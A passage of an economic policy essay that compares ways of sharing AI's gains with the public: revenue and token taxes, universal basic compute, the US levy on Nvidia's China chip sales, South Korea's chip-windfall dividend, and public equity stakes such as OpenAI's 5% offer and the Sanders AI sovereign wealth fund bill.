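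Charging a percentage of revenue avoids most of these problems. The charge on legal analysis is higher than the charge on spam if the analysis sells for more. Two companies with the same revenue pay the same amount, even if one uses fewer, more expensive tokens. Price is an imperfect measure of value to the customer, but sellers have a reason to make it track that value. The blog Streetwise Professor compares tokens to the punch cards that IBM once required its computer customers to buy. IBM couldn't see how much each customer gained from the machine, so it charged more than cost for the cards, and the heaviest users paid the most.

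A tax set as a percentage of the bill can still be higher for requests in less common languages. If such a request takes ten times as many tokens, both the bill and the tax are ten times as high. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different languages.

They prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations because a more efficient model can do the same work with half the calculations, which halves a tax on calculations but leaves a tax on tokens unchanged. This is true only of a fixed charge per token. They propose taxing a percentage of the bill, so if the more efficient model also halves the bill, their tax falls by half too.

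Valenti argues that a token charge fails in either form because, as token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes prohibitive and the revenue from a percentage charge collapses. The objection to a percentage charge leaves out how much people use AI. If the price falls tenfold and use grows twentyfold, total spending on tokens doubles, and so does the revenue from a 3% charge. Some of the growth in use could also be waste. TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026) describes research by the Stanford professor Christopher Potts into whether token use is growing faster than the value it produces. A fixed charge would tax every wasted token at the full rate, while a percentage charge would tax it in proportion to its price.

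A charge meant to share the gains from AI should therefore take a percentage of revenue. Casar's token rule is a useful addition for AI that companies give away or use themselves, because it too is based on market value rather than a count. A fixed fee makes more sense for electricity, where the amount used is easy to verify and some costs, such as new power lines, depend on it. But a fee low enough to keep data centres from moving will cover at most a small part of the wages that AI could replace.

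The percentage should also stay low while AI companies are losing money and many of their customers are businesses. As Albrecht points out, the economic cost of a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 30% charge would cost the economy about a hundred times as much as a 3% charge and raise at most ten times the revenue.

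## Sharing compute itself and the revenue from chips

Besides taxes on the use of compute, there are two other ways to share the gains. Companies and governments could hand out computing time, as Sam Altman has suggested, or pass on part of the money that chips earn. The United States has tried to take a share of the revenue from chip exports, and South Koreans are arguing over who should benefit from the tax revenue from their country's chip boom.

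### Universal basic compute

Altman described his idea on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, 2024). Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 being a future OpenAI model). They could use it, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research. According to TechSpot, he never gave further detail, so the size of the slice is unknown.

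A rough calculation gives an idea of what it might be worth. Suppose a company has two million chips, five times as many as the Stargate campus in Abilene at full size, and that an hour on one chip sells for $3. If it divided all of that time equally among 8.3 billion people, each would receive:

2 million chips × 8,760 hours × $3 ÷ 8.3 billion people = about $6.30 a year

If the company shared all its compute equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about two hours on a single chip, worth about $6.30. If only Americans shared it, each would get 52 hours, worth about $155. The number of chips and the price are both assumptions, but even with ten times as many chips, each person's worldwide share would be worth only $63. The cash experiment that Altman helped to fund paid people between $50 and $1,000 a month. A company that gave away all its compute would also have nothing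 left to sell. If it gave away a tenth of the original amount, each worldwide share would be worth 63 cents.

These figures cover only the value of the chips. A slice of GPT-7 would also include use of the model, so it would be worth more if customers paid a markup for the model.

The value also depends on what happens to the price of compute.

| | Price of a chip-hour | Hours per person | Resale value per year |
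|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | 2.1 | $6.30 |
| Price falls by 90%, same capacity | $0.30 | 2.1 | $0.63 |
| Price falls by 90%, ten times the capacity | $0.30 | 21 | $6.30 |
| Compute becomes scarce and AI work valuable | $30 | 2.1 | $63 |

In the third row, someone who uses the compute for tutoring or medical advice gets ten times as much of it, but someone who sells it to pay the rent is no better off. Altman seems to expect prices to fall. Fortune (2026) describes his vision of intelligence sold as a utility, like water or electricity, in a "forever deflationary world". Lower prices would make the slice more useful to people who need AI but a poor replacement for a salary.

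The slice is worth most in the last row, where an hour of chip time earns about as much as an hour of skilled human work. The best argument for giving people compute is that workers would hold an asset that gains value when AI replaces them. In Growiec and colleagues' model, nearly all income eventually goes to scarce hardware. But two hours is far too little. At $30 an hour, a person would need about 1,700 chip-hours to earn $50,000 a year. Giving everyone that much would take 1.6 billion chips, about 800 times as many as the example company has.

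Most people would presumably sell their share of compute, because few have any use for raw computing time. They would then have received cash indirectly, minus any broker's fee. Compute has an advantage over a fixed cash payment only because its value can rise.

In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Nicolle Weeks objects that compute credits could leave citizens dependent on private companies, and argues that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. The danger is greatest if only the issuing company accepts the credits, because it could then raise its prices or give credit holders a weaker model. The right to resell credits would help, as long as there were other buyers.

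Altman told *The Atlantic* on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he still considered fixed cash payments useful, but thought people would need a share in the gains once AI upset the balance between labour and capital. He proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

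Chips wear out and become obsolete within years. A company replaces them on its shareholders' behalf, but a public that owned compute directly would have to keep buying new chips out of its income.

### The American cut of chip sales to China

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so it can charge for permission to sell them. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). For Nvidia, the deal covered the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with the restrictions. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the deal a "beta test" that could spread to other industries (Fortune (2025)).

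Nvidia never paid, and its general counsel, Timothy Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the company had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He added that Nvidia hadn't shipped many of the chips anyway (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't show whether AMD paid anything.

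A second deal covered the H200, a much more powerful chip. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (Caixin Global (2025)). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told lawmakers that Trump had opened at 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had decided on 25%. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, quotes Huang calling access to China "a big gift".

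A seller in this position will accept a very high rate. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make. Nvidia keeps $45 after a 25% charge and $20 after a 50% charge, and either is better than no sale. In effect, the government takes part of a rent that Nvidia can earn only if the government allows the sale. But if Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone and an American customer offers $95 for the same chip, any charge above 5% makes the sale to China less profitable than the American one.

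### Is the charge legal?

Two laws are obstacles to a simple revenue share. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the Commerce Department's export office from charging fees to consider licence applications. The Constitution's Export Clause bans any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court allows user fees that pay for a government service, but the Cato Institute argues that the 15% deal was surely a tax. A percentage of revenue looks like a tax, since reviewing an expensive chip needn't cost the government more than reviewing a cheap one.

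For the H200, the administration replaced the revenue share with an import tariff. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that they must now enter the United States for a security review, where the government collects 25% on arrival, before they go on to China.

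This gave the charge the written rule that Teter had found missing, but its legal basis is still doubtful. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers chips that are not intended for use in the United States. It is hard to see how importing a chip threatens the country if the chip is only passing through. Lawfare argues that the arrangement is still an illegal licence fee, and that only Congress can impose a tax.

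The detour through the United States may even have made the constitutional problem worse, because chips that stop there for a review then leave from an American state. A separate Cato Institute article points out that the Export Clause is a weaker objection when chips go straight from Taiwan to China, because they never leave a state.

A court may not rule on any of this soon. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but it could lose the licences if it won. According to Lawfare, others in the AI supply chain, including customers, might also be able to sue.

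### What the government collected

For most of 2026 there was little revenue to collect. *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026) reported that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by late February. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

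Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it raised about $600 million that quarter. The total could be higher. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If those chips came through the United States, the tariff was due on them whether or not they reached a customer.

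Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, close to Edlich and Slok's $28 billion estimate of lost American pay. Washington received far less because Nvidia needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it could refuse the chips.

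Charging for permission also gives a government a financial interest in granting it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the first deal on these grounds, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". But the administration hasn't always put revenue first. In November 2026 it barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites the bank Jefferies' forecast that the ban could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year.

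Neither deal promised anything to workers. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend it.

### South Korea's citizens' dividend

South Korea has more to share because its companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need. The Next Web (2026) cites a projection that their combined operating profit would exceed 600 trillion won (about $430 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 90 trillion won a year earlier.

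In May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, proposed a "national dividend" in a Facebook post. He argued that the companies had built their success on an industrial base the whole nation created over half a century, so part of the gains should go back to all citizens. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that Norway's oil fund inspired him.

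Investors at first feared a new levy on profits. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1% that day, then recovered to close down 2.3% after Kim Yong-beom explained that he meant tax revenue the government was already going to receive. Samsung's pay talks were also going badly, so the post may not explain the whole fall. The president's office called the proposal his personal view.

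In September, South Korea's finance ministry forecast tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won for 2026, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026). That was 63.2 trillion won ($46.6 billion) more than the government had expected in April, or about 1.2 million won ($900) for each of some 52 million people. Stronger chip profits were one of several causes of the increase.

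By comparison, the windfall clause would collect only about $2 billion from the two companies combined under its 2020 brackets. This assumes they split the projected 600 trillion won in the same proportions as their first-half profits, which would give Samsung about $258 billion and SK hynix about $172 billion. South Korea's ordinary taxes bring in far more because they apply from the first won of profit and also cover the pay and spending that a boom creates.

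However, "excess" revenue is an unstable base for sharing because its size depends on the baseline. The payment formula is triggered when revenue exceeds the government's own forecast, so if the finance ministry predicted the boom perfectly, there would be no excess to share. The excess is 88.4 trillion won measured against the original forecast, but 63.2 trillion against the April forecast, which was 25.2 trillion higher. Compared with what the government actually collected in 2025, it is 104.7 trillion.

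Tax receipts can also lag behind profits. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that the two companies earned 245 trillion won in the first half of the year, but that Korea's corporate tax receipts from January to July rose by only 4.4 trillion won, while income tax receipts rose by 12.2 trillion.

### From dividend to Future Fund

In August the government announced a Future Fund to invest the windfall revenue in young people, regional economies, education, large AI projects and seven industries it considers promising (The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026)). Citizens would benefit indirectly if the investments succeeded.

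Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, revived the dividend proposal in December as the "K-Bonus", after real household incomes fell 2.1% in the third quarter and retail sales fell 4.2% in October. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) also notes that youth employment had fallen for 49 months in a row. That decline started before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the original cause.

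Some analysts think the government could redirect 20% of the fund's planned spending for 2027, or about 7.8 trillion won, which is 150,000 won ($114) per person. Rhie Sang-min, a researcher at the Fiscal Reform Institute, replies that the 20% rule only allows changes to existing programmes, so a dividend would need a supplementary budget. The opposition calls the plan a vote-buying handout and warns that it would feed inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates. As of early December, nobody had received a payment.

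The Korea Times (2026) reports that Samsung agreed to bonuses of up to 600 million won each in its memory division after its staff threatened to strike. The largest of these would be 4,000 times the proposed K-Bonus. Without the workers' power to stop production, the public has to wait for parliament to act.

The Future Fund also plans to spend its money faster than the Norwegian fund that inspired it. Norway aims to spend about 3% of its fund a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation, so the payments can continue after the oil runs out. The Future Fund has reserves of about 129 trillion won and plans to spend 39 trillion in 2027. If the government invested the reserves and paid out 3% a year, each person would receive about 74,000 won. That is half of the K-Bonus, but it would come every year, even after memory chip prices fell.

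### How each kind of payment grows

A gift of compute, a share of revenue and a share of tax receipts respond differently to the same boom. Suppose a company sells 20 billion chip-hours a year at $3 each, and its costs are always $40 billion. The table compares three promises: a gift of 2 billion chip-hours, 10% of revenue, and any receipts from a 25% profit tax above a forecast $5 billion. It ignores what each promise costs the company.

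| | Revenue | Profit | Gift of chip-hours | 10% of revenue | Tax above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| Price triples, same sales | $180 billion | $140 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| Price falls to $1, sales triple | $60 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| Price falls to $1, sales double | $40 billion | 0 | $2 billion | $4 billion | 0 |

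Excess tax receipts grow most when compute is scarce, because profit then rises faster than revenue. South Korea is in roughly this position. When competition pushes prices down, the excess disappears, along with any dividend that depends on it, but a revenue share still pays something.

A fixed number of chip-hours loses monetary value when compute prices fall. A promise of 10% of the company's capacity would avoid this, because at market prices that capacity is always worth the same as 10% of revenue. Altman's word "slice" suggests a share of the total, so universal basic compute would probably behave like a revenue share that people receive as computing time.

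His version is also the only one of the three meant for everyone. The K-Bonus would go to South Koreans, and the chip tariff goes to the US Treasury. The call-centre worker in Manila would get nothing from either. If the company in the first example gave away everything it had, the worker would get about $6 a year from it.

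## Giving the public shares in AI companies: from 5% to 50%

Three years before he suggested giving people compute, Sam Altman proposed giving them shares through an American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021). The fund would collect 2.5% of the value of every large company each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares.

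He expected the payment to reach about $13,500 after ten years. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double, and that the tax itself would take 15% off their value:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 85% × 2.5% ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Companies would provide about $8,500 of this and landowners about $5,100. The sum is large because the base covers most of American business. If a bank replaced its clerks with AI and its share price rose, the fund would gain too, no matter who had built the AI.

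Companies would pay by issuing new shares. A company with 975 million shares would issue 25 million more and give them to the fund, which would then own 2.5% of the company. The company would spend no cash, but each existing share would become a smaller part of the whole. After ten years at this rate, the original shareholders would own 78% of the company, and after 27 years about half. They could still grow richer if the company grew faster than the levy diluted them, so Altman wanted the rate to stay well below companies' average growth.

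Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He admitted that his levy would tempt companies to pay money out to shareholders when they should reinvest it. To ease the transition, the full 2.5% would apply only once GDP had grown by 50%. People who lost their jobs before then would get much less than $13,500.

### OpenAI's offer

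In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's paper leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from, and calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

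In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI hoped that Anthropic, Google and Meta would give similar stakes, but none had agreed. Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) cites a Financial Times source close to Anthropic who said the company wasn't even discussing the idea with the administration in June.

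The offer is much smaller than Altman's earlier plan. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would have owed about $21 billion in shares each year under the 2021 levy, so a one-time gift of 5% equals about two years' payments. A charity would also bear part of the cost, since new shares would dilute the OpenAI Foundation's stake along with everyone else's.

Nobody has settled whether the government's shares would carry voting rights, who would run the fund or how households would receive the money. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that the talks were "very preliminary", that the shares might go into investment accounts for American households, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI's plan was still unsettled in October.

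### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity, rather than 5%. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. AI sales include sales of data centres, chips, advanced robots and models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

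The government would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners, including any with extra votes. Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, would keep about 25%. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could come from one party.

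Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal that needs a majority but not enough to pass one alone. The government's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

According to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), the bill's last action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the election had made strong AI laws much more likely,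 but President Trump would still have to sign them. Trump has talked about companies giving "pieces" to the public, which is closer to OpenAI's offer than to a compulsory transfer of half.

### What each American would get

The table divides each stake among 340 million Americans. The last column is based on an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value, as Sanders proposes. The November and December figures for Anthropic use the 847 million shares in its planned Public Benefit Fund, which the company describes as a 5% stake.

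| Stake | Value | Per person, if sold at once | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, spring 2026 valuation | $48 billion | $142 | $7 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $83 a share | $70 billion | $207 | $10 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $120 a share | $102 billion | $299 | $15 |
| 50% of OpenAI, March 2026 valuation | $426 billion | $1,250 | $63 |
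| 50% of Anthropic at $120 a share | $1,020 billion | $2,990 | $149 |
| Sanders's whole fund, June 2026 estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

These numbers go out of date quickly. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in the November offering, fell below that price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, and were close to $120 on 4 December. A 5% stake gained more than $30 billion in about two weeks, but the yearly payment rose by only about $5 a person. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so its $852 billion valuation is still the one investors agreed on in March.

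The $7 trillion figure comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It implies that the businesses covered by the bill were worth $14 trillion in June. OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 13% of that total at their spring valuations, so most of the fund would be shares in other businesses, presumably chip makers and cloud companies. If Anthropic were worth $120 a share and the other businesses had lost a quarter of their value since June, the fund would be worth $5.9 trillion and the yearly payment would be about $870.

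A payout of $350 billion a year would be more than twelve times the $28 billion in pay that Edlich and Slok think AI has cost American workers so far, and equal to about one and a half percentage points of the US labour share. OpenAI's 5% would bring in about $2.1 billion a year on the same terms, and neither payout would be enough to replace a person's salary.

### What a share pays that a profit trigger does not

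A company owes nothing under a windfall clause until its profits are enormous, but a shareholder has a claim on the first dollar of profit. On a yearly profit of $50 billion, a company would owe nothing under the 2020 clause, while the owner of 5% would be entitled to $2.5 billion before tax. On $310 billion, roughly what Nvidia now earns, the company would owe $2 billion under the clause, and the 5% stake would earn $15.5 billion.

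The value of a stake also grows with the company, but the 2020 clause takes a rising share of profit, so it eventually collects more than a small stake would. A 5% stake and the clause are equal at a profit of about $1.4 trillion a year. At $11 trillion, 5% of the profit is $550 billion, while the clause would collect almost $2 trillion. OpenAI's offer is therefore better than the clause if AI companies become very successful, but worse if one of them takes over much of the economy. A 50% stake would yield more than the clause at every level of profit.

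A fund can be entitled to a share of a company's profit without receiving any cash. Suppose a company earns $100 billion and spends all of it on new data centres. A fund with 5% of the shares owns $5 billion of those retained earnings, but gets no cash until the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares. If the fund sells 5% of its holding each year, it has half as many shares left after about 14 years, and its yearly payments stay level only if the share price rises by a little over 5% a year.

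This is a serious problem for Sanders's $1,000. His bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, so unless the commission chose to sell some, the money would have to come from dividends. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet make enough profit to contribute. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per American. The government's directors could press for higher dividends, but then the companies would have less to invest.

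Estimates can also easily count the same profits twice, because a share price already includes the profits that investors expect. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year forever and want a 10% return. The company is worth $100 billion, and a 5% stake is worth $5 billion. The fund can sell the stake for $5 billion or keep it and receive $500 million a year, but it can't do both. The public gains a windfall beyond that $5 billion only if profits exceed the expected $10 billion a year.

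Sanders's office makes a similar mistake when it suggests that the fund could eventually pay for health care, education and housing if AI companies grow as fast as many analysts expect. Much of that expected growth is already reflected in the $7 trillion valuation. If investors have judged the companies correctly, the fund should earn only a normal return. At 10% a year, with 5% paid out, the payment would double in about 15 years, which would help but fall far short of covering everyone's housing.

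The office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. The government would have no investment to lose, because it would not have paid for its shares. But it would own half of the companies, so the fund would bear half of any loss. If the shares fell by 50%, the payments would also fall by 50%.

### Payout rules in Alaska and Norway

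Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, for more than forty years. A constitutional amendment created the fund in 1976, and the first money arrived in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund's assets at more than $89 billion.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers must approve the dividend like any other spending. Each Alaskan received $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. The payment fell by more than two-thirds because lawmakers needed the money for public services, not because the fund had shrunk by that much.

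Alaska now limits withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. If the state gave all of that to its roughly 740,000 residents, each would get about $6,000 a year. They got a sixth of that in 2025. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would have to approve the money each year and could likewise spend it on services as well as cheques. If Congress divided it as Alaska did, the $1,000 cheque would be about $170. The other five-sixths might still do people a lot of good, but it would go through the federal budget.

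Averaging over five years also steadies the payments. Suppose a fund worth $100 billion for many years falls to $50 billion and stays there. Under Alaska's method, the payout falls from $5 billion to $4.5 billion after the first full year at the lower value. Under Sanders's bill, which averages over one year, it falls to $2.5 billion. The slower adjustment helps households but drains the fund, since $4.5 billion is 9% of its remaining value. AI shares swing more in value than Alaska's diversified investments, so smoothing the payments from an AI fund is both more necessary and riskier.

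Under Norway's 3% guideline, a $7 trillion fund would pay out $210 billion a year, or about $620 per American. Norway puts its own payout into the government's budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. Governments may spend more in a recession, and no constitutional rule enforces the guideline. It has lasted since 2001 largely because the main parties support it, and in 2017 they lowered the limit from 4% to 3%.

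Altman worried that voters would award themselves ever larger payments, and wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax. In Alaska, the dividend itself has also needed protection from lawmakers. An American fund might need one rule to protect its capital and another to set a minimum share for households.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very unlike the industries that usually finance funds like Alaska's and Norway's. The two governments had rights over oil that no private company owned, and used the income to buy other assets. AI companies already have owners, so an AI fund needs a gift, a tax or the money to buy shares.

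The Fulcrum objects that a single gift of 5% would run out, and suggests that the government instead buy shares with money raised by regularly selling ten-year bonds. A gift needn't run out if the fund spends only its returns, but those returns would be small. Borrowing could build a much larger fund without taking anyone's property. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and earned 7% on it, it would gain $25 billion a year, or about $74 per American. But if the investments lost money, taxpayers would still owe the $1 trillion.

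### Investors who expect to lose half

Taking half of a company's existing shares doesn't undo past investment, because the data centres are already built. Economists therefore sometimes defend a surprise tax on existing wealth as harmless to investment, provided everyone believes it will never be repeated.

Sanders's levy would also apply to every new company whose AI sales later passed $200 million, so investors in a start-up would expect to lose half its value if it succeeded and still bear the full loss if it failed. A start-up that had to be worth $1.1 billion to justify the risk would bring its investors only $550 million. Founders near the threshold would have a strong reason to keep sales below it.

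The levy would also apply whenever a company issued more shares to investors or staff. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It must give the fund as many new shares as the investors buy. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors want $10 billion of shares for their $10 billion, so the earlier private owners are left with $45 billion. They lose $5 billion unless the company turns the $10 billion it raised into at least $20 billion of value.

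Companies would respond by borrowing, which doesn't trigger the levy but makes bankruptcy more likely. The matching rule protects the public from dilution but imposes a permanent 50% charge on new share capital. A less strict rule could let the fund's percentage fall when new investors pay a fair price. The fund's stake would then be a smaller part of a larger company and worth just as much.

Sanders answers the charge of expropriation by arguing that the public has a claim to the result because companies trained their models on books, code and conversations that the public created. This argument supports some payment but doesn't show why the public should get half. The levy would probably also face a court challenge. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property and restricts federal taxes on owning property, which may be why the bill calls the levy an excise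 tax on AI activity.

OpenAI's 5% avoids these problems because it is voluntary and shareholders lose little. Nolan points out that giving shares away before they trade publicly costs relatively little and earns political goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. Their motives affect what the government might be expected to do in return, though not what the shares are worth.

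### One industry and one country

Sanders's fund would keep nearly everything in the AI industry, so it could lose much of its value in a crash. Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of companies abroad, and Alaska's also owns a wide range of assets.

There is a good argument for keeping a fund somewhat concentrated in AI companies, because their shares, like compute, are likely to be worth most if AI replaces workers. If AI disappoints, the shares fall but workers keep their jobs. The shares therefore work a little like insurance, and a fund that sold them to buy property or government bonds would lose some of that protection.

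The insurance fails if AI replaces workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to customers and to the firms that use AI. A bank that cuts its staff owes Sanders's fund nothing unless it also sells AI. OpenAI's paper addresses this better by including firms that adopt AI, and Altman's 2021 levy is better still because it covers every large company.

As proposed, neither kind of fund would insure anyone outside the United States. Sanders's bill describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and says that its wealth must benefit humanity, but promises a decent standard of living only to people in the United States. If the training data justifies the levy, foreign writers and programmers have as good a claim as American ones. An equal share for everyone in the world would come to about $42 a year from Sanders's fund and 26 cents from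 OpenAI's 5%.

Supporters could reply that a national parliament can tax only what it has power over, and that its voters expect the proceeds. Other countries could apply the same idea to companies that sell to them. Altman suggested a similar test, based on the share of revenue earned in the United States, to stop American companies from escaping abroad. But several governments can't each take half of the same company, so they would need to divide a single levy based on where sales took place. Like a tax on tokens, this would leave out workers in Manila who had served American customers.

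### A government that regulates what it owns

In July 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Axios notes that a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Slack-Jorgensen's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* cites Tad DeHaven, who has raised the same concern about regulators becoming shareholders.

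The larger the public's stake, the more expensive it is for the public when a safety rule lowers the value of AI companies. If a rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% holding would lose about $4.3 billion, which is tiny relative to the federal budget. A rule that reduced the value of all AI companies by 10% would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year, and politicians who wanted the rule would have to explain the smaller cheques.

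The government already has a similar interest because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. But it taxes OpenAI's rivals at the same rate, so it has no financial reason to favour any one of them. Owning shares in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, warns that a government shareholder might protect established and well-connected companies. Owning the same percentage of every large developer would reduce favouritism among them, but new competitors would still threaten the value of the government's shares.

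Sanders wants the government on company boards because it could refuse to put profit first. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends" as well as their income. The scholars who used the LPE Project, a site about law and political economy, to propose an equity tax also want the public to have a voice inside AI companies. But investors would pay less for a company whose directors could sacrifice its profits, so a fund with this much control would probably be worth less than the $7 trillion Sanders calculates, which assumes the companies are run for profit.

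A common owner could also weaken the race between developers. A fund that owned half of every laboratory would have much less stake in which came first, and its directors could support a delay for testing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rival companies compete. That rule protects customers from a government-backed cartel, but it might also stop the commission from slowing several companies together.

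People who want the money without the conflict could give the fund non-voting shares and managers whom the regulator can't instruct. The public would then have no say in how the companies are run. Politicians would still have an interest in high share prices, although they couldn't use the shares to favour a company. Someone would also have to decide how to spend the income from the shares. The US government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, and Axios reports that the shares had risen by almost 400% by July 2026, helped by a general rally in chip shares. According to Fortune (2026), income from such holdings goes back to the government with no specific use defined in advance, and no rule would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

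Norway keeps its oil fund out of domestic companies and limits it to 10% of the votes in any foreign one. The Norwegian state separately owns 67% of Equinor, the country's main oil producer, but one ministry manages the shares and another regulates the industry. Sanders's commission would have some of this separation, because its members would serve fixed terms and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But the president would appoint them and would also direct officials who decide which AI models are safe to release.

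## What each promise would pay out of the same gain

A 5% stake, a 3% charge and a clause with a 20% bracket can't be ranked by their percentages, because each percentage applies to a different sum. They are easier to compare in a single hypothetical economy.

### The scenario

Suppose AI raises world output from $100 trillion to $110 trillion a year while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. These round numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

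| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $100 trillion | $110 trillion | +$10 trillion |
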